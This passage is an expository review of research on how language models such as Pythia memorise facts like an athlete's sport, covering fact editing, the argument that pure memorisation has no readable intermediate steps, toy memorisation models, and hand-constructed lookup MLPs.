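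The main rival hypothesis is that the early layers already compute a rough version of the sport, which the later layers only clean up and strengthen. In that case, the later layers need only a weak "plays basketball" signal, whereas under the hashing hypothesis they need information that identifies Jordan and no other basketball player. Both kinds of information are present at the same time, in overlapping directions, and a neuron such as L5N6045 could be using both. To distinguish the two hypotheses, an experiment would have to remove one kind of information while leaving the other intact, which the orthogonal projection failed to do.

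### Retraining a single fact

In a comment on the overview by Nanda and colleagues, Roger Dearnaley proposed changing a fact instead of trying to isolate it. The experiment would keep the attention fixed and train the existing MLPs 2 to 6 on the full list of athletes with one fact changed, such as listing Michael Jordan's sport as baseball. More famous athletes would appear more often in the list, as they do in ordinary text. The training would penalize moving the weights away from their original values. Afterwards, the researchers would see which weights had changed the most. They could repeat the experiment for the same athlete to see whether the same weights changed again, then for other athletes, and then for an unrelated fact such as Jordan's shirt number.

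Dearnaley expected the results to distinguish between the two hypotheses, as well as mixtures of several algorithms. If whole-name detectors output all of Jordan's facts, changing his sport and changing his number should affect many of the same neurons. If the model hashes names, the early layers could stay nearly unchanged. To change his sport, training could subtract Jordan's code from the input weights of basketball neurons in the later layers and add it to those of baseball neurons. Changing his number would affect other neurons.

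However, the choice of penalty would influence the answer. Dearnaley suggested combining a penalty on the absolute size of the changes, which favors large changes to a few weights, with one on their squares, which favors tiny changes to many. A fact could therefore look concentrated or spread out depending on the mixture.

Nanda replied with a more basic objection. The proposal resembles ROME, the editing method Meng and colleagues introduced. According to Nanda, ROME inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones", and may also suppress the old ones, rather than really editing them. Suppose one layer adds 3 to Jordan's basketball score. Training can make the model say "baseball" by removing that contribution, or by leaving it alone and having another layer subtract 3 from basketball and add 3 to baseball. Both changes give the same answer, but the second leaves the weights that stored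 the original fact unchanged.

Research on editing supports this concern. Geva and colleagues had noted successful edits outside the traced locations. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) concluded from these edits that finding where a model carries a fact and finding the best place to change it are different questions. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) separately trained each of 160 parts of a Llama model, five in each of its 32 layers, and did similar tests on two other models. Training almost any part of any layer changed facts with nearly perfect success.

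Training can also store new facts outside the early lookup. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, trained Pythia 2.8B and three other models on facts about invented films, such as which actors had starred together. They then inserted the retrained weights into the original model only at selected token positions. Using them at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered almost all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases the last token alone was enough, even though the model had processed the name with its old weights. Dearnaley's proposal would prevent this by training only MLPs 2 to 6 at the name.

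Restricting the training in this way seems to help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the Google DeepMind team's athletes to study three larger models, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They first repeated the probe experiment and found that accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model. They then trained the models to name a new sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either the MLPs in those layers or parts of the model chosen in other ways, such as by their effect on the output.

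On the original prompt, all the methods worked about equally well. But after training the parts with the largest effect on the output, a probe could still recover the old sport from the early layers, with almost 100% accuracy at its peak. The model had learned to give a new answer while still looking up the old one, much as Nanda described. Training the early lookup layers left less information about the old sport. It was also the only method whose edits worked well on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy on the new sport was more than 40 percentage points higher than the other methods'.

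Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts could come back. They retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and measured accuracy on the other half. Up to 63% of the lost accuracy returned when the edit had targeted parts with a large effect on the output, compared with about 20% when it had targeted the lookup layers. Some cruder methods, including training randomly chosen MLPs, did almost as well as editing the lookup layers, so this test is weaker evidence about where the facts are than the probe results.

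These edits changed many athletes at once, so they can't show which weights one athlete's sport depends on. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and recorded which internal features changed. Across 500 such edits, nearly all the features in the edited model's circuit at first seemed more active than before. When Friedman and Song counted only changes larger than those on prompts about facts the edit should not have affected, 14.0% had become more active, while 3.2% of the features in the original circuit had become less active. The editing method, a successor to ROME, modifies layers chosen in advance, so the changed features show how the edit affected later processing, not which weights had stored the old fact.

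Even if training is limited to MLPs 2 to 6, the model could still learn to cancel the old fact within those layers. For example, MLP 6 might learn to subtract the basketball signal that MLP 5 still writes. To check for this, researchers could fit probes to unedited athletes and apply them to Jordan after every layer. If basketball were detectable after layer 5 but not after layer 6, the training would have hidden the old fact without removing it.

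## The argument that memorised facts have no intermediate steps to find

After the experiments on MLPs 2 to 6, the Google DeepMind team still couldn't explain how these layers get from a name to a sport. In its fourth post, the team argues that a network which has purely memorised its answers has no meaningful steps between input and output. If that is right, the team failed more because of the task than because of its methods, and researchers would face the same problem with most isolated facts in any language model.

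The argument runs as follows:

1. To explain a network as a circuit, researchers break its computation into simple operations whose inputs and outputs mean something in terms of the problem.
2. An intermediate result has such a meaning only if it is a macrofeature that helps determine the answer.
3. A pure memorisation task has no such macrofeatures, by definition.
4. So a network that does a pure memorisation task has no circuit explanation. The only exact account of what it computes is the complete table of inputs and outputs.

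### Microfeatures and macrofeatures

In a pure memorisation task, the examples you have seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

A microfeature describes an input in highly specific terms, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes it in general terms that fit many inputs, such as "first name is George". The team took this distinction from physics, where you can describe a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule or by its pressure, volume and temperature. Many questions about a gas need only the second description. A memorisation problem is like a question that requires knowing about every molecule.

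Google DeepMind illustrates the difference with two sets of colored points. In the first, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and nearly every point in a cluster has the same color. A network can predict a new point's color from its cluster, so "is in the top left cluster" is a relevant macrofeature. In the second, the team assigned the colors at random, so a point's position doesn't help predict its color, and a network has to learn the points one by one.

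"Plays basketball" is also a macrofeature, and it is obviously relevant to who plays basketball. The team excludes it because it is the answer. The network has this feature only after the lookup has succeeded, so it can't be an intermediate step.

A memorising network could therefore represent only two kinds of things between the name and the sport. The first is macrofeatures that don't matter for the answer. For example, Pythia keeps "first name is George" in the residual stream through all five MLPs, but that doesn't explain how the model finds George Brett's sport. The second is mixtures of microfeatures that have no simpler description.

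### Every neuron as a lookup table

In a small invented network with such a mixture, neuron A pushes the output towards basketball by the amount of its activation, and neuron B pushes it towards baseball by the amount of its own.

| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | George Brett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| A minus B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Predicted sport | basketball | basketball | baseball |

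On these three inputs, we can write neuron A exactly as a weighted sum of microfeatures, each of which is 1 for one athlete and 0 for the others:

A = 5 × is_michael_jordan + 1 × is_tim_duncan + 2 × is_george_brett

Neuron A is more active for Brett than for Duncan, so it isn't a basketball detector. Neuron B has the athletes in the same order, so no threshold on either neuron separates the two sports. But the difference between the two activations gives the right sport for all three athletes. The network's output is a sum of lookup tables, one for each neuron, and training only has to make the sum correct. Adding 10 to both neurons' activations for Brett would leave the difference unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the individual entries to make sense.

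Researchers can describe any network this way on a finite set of inputs, such as the 70,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. But a network that generalises often has a better description. If a neuron's table has high values for exactly the images with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a vertical edge on the left" is shorter and also covers new images. Google DeepMind claims that in pure memorisation the table is the only description.

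The table isn't much of an explanation. It has about 500 million entries, one for each pairing of the 50,000 neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 with the roughly 10,000 combinations of first names and surnames. That is nearly twice the number of weights it is supposed to explain, which is 262 million. The table also doesn't show how the weights produce its entries.

However, the lack of relevant macrofeatures doesn't by itself make a network unreadable. A network with one neuron per athlete would also solve a pure memorisation task, and it would be easy to understand because its intermediate states would be single microfeatures with obvious meanings. The argument therefore also needs the claim that training won't produce such a tidy solution.

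Nanda and colleagues defend this claim in their overview. They argue that one neuron per person would be very wasteful, and that more efficient schemes might also be readable, but they see no particular reason for the model to use one. They describe training as a curve-fitting problem with many dense solutions, in which we should expect order only where the problem has structure to exploit. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives some support to the point about waste. It reports that studies consistently find that trained models store facts at the asymptotically optimal rate, so the number of parameters grows no faster with the number of facts than it has to. That makes one neuron per athlete unlikely, but it doesn't show that an efficient solution has to be disordered, which is an empirical question about trained networks.

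### Is recalling a sport pure memorisation?

The athlete task isn't quite pure memorisation, because a probe on the summed name vectors was correct about 50% of the time. It would reach that score if it could identify the sport from the tokens for a quarter of the athletes and guessed at random for the rest.

But the test athletes were new only to the probe, not to Pythia, so this doesn't mean that Pythia could guess the sport of a quarter of the athletes it had never read about. When a surname's embedding encodes the sport of its one famous bearer, the probe finds a fact that Pythia has already memorised in a table with one row per token. A name's cultural origin, by contrast, could help predict the sport of an athlete nobody has heard of. The 50% combines both kinds of hint, and separating them would require testing athletes who became known after Pythia's training. The team ignored both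 for practical purposes, which seems reasonable for most athletes.

Google DeepMind calls the mixed case "memorisation with rules of thumb". For example, adding "s" gives the right English plural most of the time, but you have to memorise "children". A network that does this well should contain a readable circuit for the rule and a lookup for the exceptions, and the argument still applies to the lookup. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes studying such mixtures by giving a classifier a second output, which has to predict a random label assigned to each training example while the rest of the network learns the real classes. The second output can succeed only by using information specific to individual examples. Penalising its success during training discourages the network from keeping that information.

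Correlated facts offer another kind of shortcut. The researchers' example is a set of points that are red or blue and also crosses or circles. Neither property follows any rule, but blue points are nearly always circles, so it should be more efficient to learn the two together. Facts about athletes are correlated too. The three big American leagues have 92 teams, so a player's team takes about 6.5 bits to store, and storing the sport separately takes another 1.6. A model that stored only the team and derived the sport from it would save a fifth of the total. "Plays for the Chicago Bulls" would then be a readable intermediate step towards "basketball", although the model would still have to look up the team. The experiment with nine facts about Michael Jordan doesn't suggest that Pythia does this, since mostly different neurons mattered for "NBA" and for "basketball".

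### Steps that the task itself doesn't contain

Whether something is a microfeature depends on the task. Michael Jordan is only one of 1,500 examples in the team's prompts, but he comes up often in ordinary text, where recognizing him helps a model predict "Bulls", "NBA" and "Space Jam". A commenter on the overview therefore counted "is Michael Jordan" as a macrofeature in the fourth post's terms.

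This seems to me the most serious objection to the second and third premises, because Pythia learned to predict text and never trained on a list of athletes and sports. A state that means "this is Michael Jordan", formed before the model looks up anything about him, would help it predict text. The experiment with nine facts found no individual neurons that fill this role, but a direction spread over many neurons could, as the codes in the hashing hypothesis would. Nanda and colleagues thought it fairly likely that the model has a feature for each such person, but they doubted that finding it would explain how the weights compute it. The step from the person to the sport would also remain a lookup.

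Another commenter suggested that models might store some facts by way of others, as people do with mnemonics. The commenter's example was from Base64, a system for writing data as text, in which "VA==" stands for the letter T. Someone memorising this could notice that VA and T make VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax. "VA==" then reminds them of the tax, which reminds them of T.

A list of codes and letters would not reveal this step, because the step relies on something the person already knew. A language model also knows a great deal when it comes across a new fact, so it could use that knowledge in the same way. Facts that look purely memorised could then have meaningful intermediate states, but the meaning would be different for every fact, so researchers would have to find them one at a time. The commenter offered this as a possibility, without evidence that Pythia or any other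 model does it.

Google DeepMind also considered that the computation might be organized in a structured way even if its intermediate states mean nothing. Its example is bagging, a statistical technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Suppose 101 neurons each pick the right one of two sports 55% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 neurons this rises to more than 99.9%. A trained network might work similarly, with each neuron contributing slightly to the answer and the sum determining it.

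This would explain why removing one neuron usually does so little, but not why the baseball neuron in layer 5 is far more accurate than one of thousands of weak predictors should be. The team didn't test the idea. Whenever it had refuted one of its two earlier hypotheses, many similar ones remained, often harder to test. It also wasn't sure the answer would be useful. If the lookup resembled bagging, we would know something about its statistics but still have no meaningful states to inspect or use.

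The team also suggested asking why a model gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and might trace "basketball" to particular documents about Jordan. That would be informative about Pythia, which memorised facts as a side effect of learning to predict text, but it would not explain how the five MLPs work.

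### Did the study have too little data?

A rival explanation for the failure is that the lookup has structure, but the team saw too little of it. The five MLPs have more than 100,000 weights for each of the 2,400 or so bits in the athletes' sports. Liu's *Memory 2* cites a measurement that transformers can memorise 3.6 bits of random data per parameter. At that rate, the five layers could store about 940 million bits, roughly 400,000 times the information in the athletes' sports. Pythia probably doesn't use all of that capacity, but the sports can only be a tiny part of what these weights are used for.

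So the team saw only a small part of each neuron's behaviour. A neuron that responds to people who have acted in films, for example, would fire for Michael Jordan, because of *Space Jam*, and for a few other athletes. Its activations would look like an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures to someone sorting athletes by sport, but the pattern would be obvious to someone who had also tested it on actors.

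Nanda and colleagues reply that toy models were no easier. They trained networks with one or two MLP layers to map pairs of integers to random binary labels. They knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked, yet they found neither sparsity nor meaningful intermediate states. The overview refers readers to the fourth post for this work, but that post contains no experiments. When readers asked why, the team said they had run several but left them out because the results were all negative.

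That reply is weak for two reasons. Nobody outside the team can check how hard it looked, and the toy models can't show whether Pythia's early layers purely memorise. The toy models' labels are random, so their task has no rules to learn. Their results suggest that a network that purely memorises is hard to interpret even when data is plentiful. But if Pythia's early layers also contain rules of thumb, or features that make sense only across many kinds of facts, the shortage of data could still have hidden them.

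### A toy model in public

*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025), a blog post, describes a toy model close to the unpublished ones. The network adds the embeddings of two tokens, passes the sum through one layer of neurons and predicts the random bit assigned to each possible pair. This is much like the effective model of Pythia, but with one MLP instead of five.

The post includes a three-by-three example that two neurons can solve exactly. With names in place of its tokens, the table to memorise is:

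| | Jordan | Duncan | Brett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| George | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One neuron has an input weight of 1 for Michael, George, Jordan and Brett, 0 for the other names, and a constant of −1. After the ReLU, it outputs 1 for Michael Jordan, Michael Brett, George Jordan and George Brett, and 0 for everyone else. The other neuron works the same way, with a weight of 1 for Michael, Tim and Duncan, so it outputs 1 for Michael Duncan and Tim Duncan. Adding the two outputs gives the whole table.

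A single neuron's table is therefore far from arbitrary. With 100 first names and 100 surnames, it has 10,000 entries, but about 200 numbers determine them all, one for each name plus a constant. This partly counters the claim that nothing simpler than the table exists. In Pythia, though, this simpler description holds only for MLP 2, and only if we ignore the rescaling before the layer. Later MLPs also receive MLP 2's output, which already depends on the combination of names.

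The trained networks were messier than the example. Their weights took fractional values, some neurons subtracted from the total, and the solution was spread fairly evenly over all the neurons. With random embeddings, a network could learn the table perfectly once it had about half as many parameters as the table had entries, which is 2 bits per parameter. The best design the author could construct stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, and the author couldn't explain exactly how training did better. Others have since tried to close gaps like this by building lookup networks by hand. The post also assumes that the layers involved in recall hardly interact, but Pythia's performance dropped when the team cut the connections between them.

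### Order in other networks that memorise

Some memorising networks do look orderly from the right angle. Eleven months before the athlete study appeared, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, described toy networks they had trained at the AI company Anthropic. Each input was a list of 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero. The network had to compress it into two numbers and then reconstruct it:

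output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When the training set was small, the 10,000 features looked like a confusing scatter when plotted in the two-dimensional space, but the training examples formed a regular polygon with one example at each corner. This arrangement works well for storing examples because a straight line can separate any corner of the polygon from all the others, so a neuron with a threshold can pick out a single example. When the training set was very large, the network arranged five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. For sizes in between, neither plot showed a clear pattern.

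Henighan and colleagues call these two regimes "data point features" and "generalizing features", which correspond closely to microfeatures and macrofeatures. The independent researcher Adam Jermyn replicated the results and found that the networks began to generalize once each feature had occurred about ten times in the training data. Jermyn also repeated a single example five times in a set of 30,000, and the network represented it separately, alongside four general features. Pythia might represent a very famous athlete in the same way.

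These results show that a network can arrange microfeatures neatly, though the pattern is visible only if the right thing is plotted. This network only had to reproduce its input, so the results don't show how a network looks up an arbitrary answer. The clean polygons also depended on careful tuning and on training examples that were nearly orthogonal, which athletes' names are not, because so many of them share a token.

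Image classifiers trained on random labels are closer to pure memorisation. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same photographs with the same random labels. All of them learned the training labels almost perfectly. As training went on, they became more confident about new photographs and disagreed with each other more. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed. So random labels don't lead training to one particular solution, and an explanation of one memorising network might not fit another. We would expect this if many dense solutions exist and training ends up in whichever is nearby.

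Attri and Guth also found something that looks like evidence for shared structure. The more images a network had to memorise, the fewer times it needed to see each one. The number of presentations needed to reach 95% accuracy followed

t(n) = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. With random labels and a constant batch size, a was 34.7 and b was about 75,000. That is close to 60 presentations per image for about 3,000 images, but only 36 for 50,000. They conclude that the network doesn't store each example independently, although they don't know the mechanism.

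The formula may have a more mundane explanation. Multiplying both sides by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b. Each image adds a fixed number, a, while b is a one-time addition of about 75,000 that was almost the same for true labels, random labels and even random pixels. Any network might need such a start-up phase before it can learn much, and a larger training set spreads those presentations over more images. In that case the images needn't help each other, and the formula is no evidence of structure in the finished network.

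The clearest structure comes from a small, one-layer transformer that Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Each subject had up to 16 relations, such as birthplace or occupation, and each relation had a randomly chosen attribute. Because the attributes were random, the network had to memorise them, but it still learned a scheme that people can understand. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors for all its attributes, one per relation, and the MLP selected the attribute for the relation in the question.

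To test this, the researchers changed one attribute in a subject's vector. The answer to the question about that attribute changed, while the answers to other questions stayed mostly the same. Then they froze the network, invented new facts and wrote these into the subjects' embeddings. The MLP retrieved many of the new facts, so it can't simply have memorised the old ones. When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, about 80% of the errors were true facts about the right subject that answered a different question.

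This result is consistent with the argument, even though the network memorises random facts and has readable parts. The memorising happens in the embedding table, which has a separate row for each subject and needs no further explanation. The readable parts come afterwards and work with attributes that the table has already supplied. Google DeepMind had excluded such attributes from its argument.

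Pythia has no such row for a two-token name, so its early MLPs have to produce the vector that the toy network simply looks up. In a control experiment closer to this situation, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the embeddings at random values, which forced the facts into the other weights. The network could still memorise everything, but it needed vectors of 512 dimensions instead of 128 to handle 16 relations, and the attributes were no longer readable from the subjects' embeddings. The experiment therefore doesn't explain the hard part of Pythia's lookup. The researchers suggest that in real models the orderly vectors may form in intermediate layers, especially for names of several tokens. They also caution that their theory doesn't yet cover multi-token names or correlated facts.

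Correlations between facts may matter a great deal. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained networks to memorise a graph made of many separate chains that meet at one central point. In one version the networks saw only single links, such as "node 17 is next to node 402". Small networks with frozen embeddings stored these links as a plain list. When the embeddings were trainable, they came to reflect the graph's wider structure, and the first and last nodes of a chain ended up close together although no training example had contained both.

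This happened without any pressure to save space. On a tiny graph, the plain list also took only two training steps to find, compared with about 100 for the map. So it isn't safe to assume, as Nanda and colleagues do, that training produces order only where the task rewards it.

However, the map reflects how the facts connect, and in the athlete task each athlete is linked only to one of three sports, so the only groups on such a map would be the three sports. Pythia learned far more about each athlete, including teammates, leagues, cities and draft years, and many of these facts link one athlete to another. A study limited to three sports would be a poor way to test whether Pythia's early layers organize people by such links.

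## Building a lookup network by hand

Another way to test whether researchers understand a lookup is to have them build one. If they know how a network stores facts, they should be able to calculate its weights from a list of facts, without any training, and get a network that stores about as much as a trained one of the same size. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describe most earlier research as forensic because it starts from a trained model and tries to reverse-engineer where the facts are. The athlete study takes this approach too. Researchers who build a network start instead from a mechanism they already understand and measure how much it can store.

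The test is hard because the hand-built network is compared with a trained one. A network with one neuron per athlete is easy to write down, but it uses far more neurons than a trained network would.

### Two tokens and a random label

In July 2026, the interpretability researchers Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq turned this test into a public challenge. They cite the sport an athlete plays as a clear example of a memorised fact, as opposed to a general procedure such as addition. In their toy task, a network reads two tokens and must predict a third. Which pairs have a label and which label each pair gets are both random, so there are no rules of thumb to learn.

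They first tested which part of a transformer memorises facts. They built a one-layer transformer with parts they could switch on and off, trained every version, and searched for the largest number of facts, out of 1,024, that each could learn without a mistake. The MLP mattered most. Networks with an MLP learned 60% to 373% more facts than those without one, depending on the other parts. The gain was largest when the MLP's neurons were the only non-linear part of the network, as we would expect from a task that requires combining two tokens.

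Attention turned out to be unnecessary. Linsefors and Bushnaq compared ordinary learned attention with attention fixed at equal weights, and with a version that had no attention at all. The version without attention used separate embedding tables for the first and second tokens and added the two vectors. It did as well as the other two or better, which fits the finding in Pythia that a sum of two name vectors was enough to start the lookup. Fixed attention generally beat learned attention, by up to 39%. Learned attention can do everything that fixed attention can, so it must have been harder to train.

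These figures measure what training finds, which can be less than what a network can hold, so a hand-built network could beat a trained one. A reader of the challenge demonstrated this with a design that had done almost as badly as having no MLP. Training never got it beyond 504 facts, but it got 672 right when the reader copied in the weights of a similar network without normalization that had learned those 672 facts. The same weights work in both networks because normalization in this design only multiplies each vector by a positive number, which doesn't change which label has the highest score.

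For the challenge itself, the researchers reduced the network to two steps:

hᵣ = ReLU(aᵣ(t₁) + bᵣ(t₂))

score(s) = Σᵣ uₛᵣ hᵣ

Here aᵣ(t₁) is the weight from the first token to neuron r, bᵣ(t₂) is the weight from the second token, and uₛᵣ is the weight from neuron r to label s. The network predicts the label with the highest score. Entrants can use any recipe to choose the weights, including solving equations, but not gradient descent or another general-purpose optimizer. The recipe is supposed to explain how the weights store the facts, and an optimizer could find working weights without providing that explanation.

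### Neurons that stay silent for the right answer

The obvious design, giving each label a set of neurons that all fire for its facts, can fail because neurons fire at different strengths. Other neurons would fire for each fact too. With some luck, no wrong label would have its whole set active, but a wrong label with three very active neurons could still outscore the right label with four weakly active ones.

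Linsefors therefore reversed the rule, so that all the neurons assigned to a label stay silent for every fact with that label. ReLU makes a silent neuron output exactly zero, however negative its input. Each neuron has a weight of −1 to the labels it is assigned to and 0 to all others. The right label then scores exactly 0, and a wrong label scores below 0 if at least one of its neurons fires.

Here is a small example with an invented pattern of facts. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, while Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play baseball. Neurons 1 and 2 belong to basketball, and neurons 3 and 4 belong to baseball. They have these input weights:

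| | Michael | Tim | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

For Michael Jordan, neuron 1 receives 1 − 1 = 0 and neuron 2 receives −1 + 1 = 0, so both basketball neurons are silent. Neuron 3 receives 1 + 1 = 2 and fires, which counts against baseball. The four names give these results:

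| Name | Neurons 1 to 4 | Basketball score | Baseball score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Tim Duncan | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Michael Duncan | 2, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0, 2, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

One neuron per sport would not be enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan together give a neuron the same total input as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so a neuron that doesn't fire for either of the first two names can't fire for both of the others. Basketball therefore needs one neuron to rule out Michael Duncan and another to rule out Tim Jordan.

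In a larger network the labels share neurons. Four neurons can form six different pairs, so they could serve six labels with two neurons each. A shared neuron has to stay silent for the facts of all its labels, which makes its weights harder to choose. The recipe handles one neuron at a time:

1. List all the facts whose labels use the neuron.
2. Give a weight of −1 to the first tokens that occur most often in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
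3. If a fact in the list has no token with a weight of −1, give both of its tokens a weight of 0.
4. Give every other token a weight of 1.

A listed fact now has either two zeros or at least one −1, so its total can't be above zero. The remaining weights of 1 make the neuron fire for as many other pairs as possible. The researchers tried a range of values for the recipe's two settings, the number of neurons per label and the share of tokens that get −1 in the second step.

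### How the hand-coded networks compare

Linsefors and Bushnaq measured how the number of stored facts grows with the width of the network, scaling the number of neurons and the vocabularies along with it. When a network only had to get 90% of its facts right, the number of facts grew as the width to the power of 1.93 for hand-coded networks and 1.97 for trained ones. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the number of facts by 3.8 or 3.9 and the number of weights by 4, so in both cases the number of facts is roughly proportional to the number of weights. But trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts as hand-coded networks of the same size.

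A hybrid version kept the hand-coded input weights and trained only the output weights. It stored about 3.5 times fewer facts than a fully trained network, but did considerably better than a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-coded input weights do help.

When the networks had to get every fact right, the hand-coded ones did much worse. Trained networks stored about 27 times as many facts at one size, and the gap widened as the networks grew. Trained networks still stored only about 3.5 times as many facts as the hybrid. The researchers suspect a flaw in their method but have not identified it.

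A rough calculation shows one reason why perfect accuracy could require so many more neurons. Suppose there are 100 labels with ten neurons each, and every neuron of a wrong label fires half the time, independently of the others. For one fact in 1,024, all ten neurons of a particular wrong label are silent, and that label ties with the right one. With 99 wrong labels, about 9% of facts have at least one tie, just few enough for 90% accuracy. To store 1,000 facts with probably no ties, each label would need about 20 neurons. But if the total number of neurons stayed the same, each neuron would serve twice as many labels and have to stay silent for twice as many facts, so it would fire less often and rule out fewer wrong answers.

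The trained weights also look different. The recipe's input weights are all −1, 0 or 1. In networks trained on the same number of facts, the weights form a tight cluster at zero and two wider ones, one positive and one negative. The weights spread out much more in networks trained on as many facts as they can hold. The clearest difference is that trained networks seem to identify a label by which neurons are active, while the recipe uses which neurons are silent. The recipe would therefore be a different mechanism even if it stored as many facts as training does.

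The researchers also describe a design that stores far more but looks even less like a trained network. It needs one more neuron than there are tokens, which the challenge doesn't allow. In terms of names, each first name has its own neuron, and one extra neuron is always on. " Michael" switches off the neurons of all other first names with a large negative weight. " Jordan" then writes the number of the sport into the one that is left. If baseball is 1, basketball is 2 and football is 3, the Michael neuron has an activation of 2 for Michael Jordan. The output weights can turn this number into scores with the formula

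score(s) = 2sh − s²

where h is the neuron's activation, s is the number of the sport, and the always-on neuron supplies the second term. For h = 2, the scores are 3 for baseball, 4 for basketball and 3 for football. With 100 first names and 100 surnames, 101 neurons could store a sport for all 10,000 combinations. Anyone can read the facts off the weights, because the weight from " Jordan" to the Michael neuron is simply the number for basketball. The researchers doubt that training would find such a solution, in which only two neurons are active for each fact. It wouldn't fit into one of Pythia's MLP layers either, since those have about 10,000 neurons for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

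Soon after the challenge appeared, Bushnaq commented that AI agents had made rapid progress on it. Agents run by Bushnaq and Dan Braun had already found hand-coded solutions that seemed to perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The agents were then looking for solutions whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks. Bushnaq wanted to check the results further before publishing them. Bushnaq's list of forum posts, which runs to 19 August 2026, doesn't include a follow-up. If the results hold up, the gap of 9.7 was due to the limits of one recipe, and people can now write down a lookup as compact as a trained one. Whether people also understand that lookup depends on what the agents' recipes look like.

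### Writing the table into the weights

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) at Stanford had already used a different method to build networks closer to trained ones. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* treats a fact as a link from a key vector to a value vector, such as from France to Paris. An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other, which is much like how language models choose their next token.

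Counting the possible sets of facts gives a lower limit on the size of such a network. With K keys and V values, there are V^K possible sets, so specifying one takes K log₂ V bits, or about 10,000 bits for 1,000 keys and 1,000 values. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to K log V. Trained language models reach this optimal rate. An earlier construction by Eshaan Nichani and others had a much weaker guarantee, under which the number of weights could exceed the limit by a factor of the eleventh power of a logarithm.

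The new construction uses a gated MLP, in which one set of neurons multiplies the output of another:

g(x) = D E (σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ax))

Here ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Recent models such as Llama and Qwen use gated MLPs. The paper also covers plain MLPs, which Pythia uses.

A companion post, *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, starts with a case that works much like the design with one neuron per first name. Each input has a 1 in one place, a −1 in another, and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the places stand for Michael, Jordan and Duncan, and Michael Jordan is the vector (1, −1, 0). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), so the gate lets through only the first entry of Ax, the Michael entry. That entry is

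A(Michael, Michael) − A(Michael, Jordan)

Setting the first number to 0 and the second to minus the desired output gives exactly that output. For Michael Duncan, the same gate opens, but the network reads A(Michael, Duncan) instead. The matrix A is a table of facts with a row for each first token and a column for each second token.

Real key vectors are not so tidy, so the Stanford researchers fill the gating matrix G with random numbers. Because this fixes how strongly each gate opens for each key, the output is a linear function of the entries in A. Each fact gives one linear equation, so they can solve for A directly if it has at least as many entries as there are facts. In a gated layer with the same dimensions as one of Pythia's MLPs, A has about 26 million entries, so the layer could assign a freely chosen number to each of about 26 million keys.

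The method guarantees this for all key vectors except a vanishingly small set, but sums of name vectors may fall in that set. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan always add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, whereas four vectors picked at random would almost never do so. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically cover two-token names. Linsefors and Bushnaq ran into the same problem with older constructions, most of which assume inputs without such coincidences. They did get an adapted version of the Stanford method to work on their token pairs. In preliminary tests it beat both their hand-coded network and their hybrid, but performed well short of trained networks. They kept their own recipe because they thought training was unlikely to produce the Stanford solution.

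So far, the method produces a single number. Repeating it for each of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of a value vector would take far too many weights. Dugan and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that the output give the right value the highest score. An output equal to the right value can fail to do this. Suppose two values point in the same direction, with lengths 1 and 2, and the shorter one is correct. An output equal to the shorter value gives scores of 1 and 2, so the network picks the wrong one. The opposite vector gives scores of −1 and −2, so the network picks the correct one.

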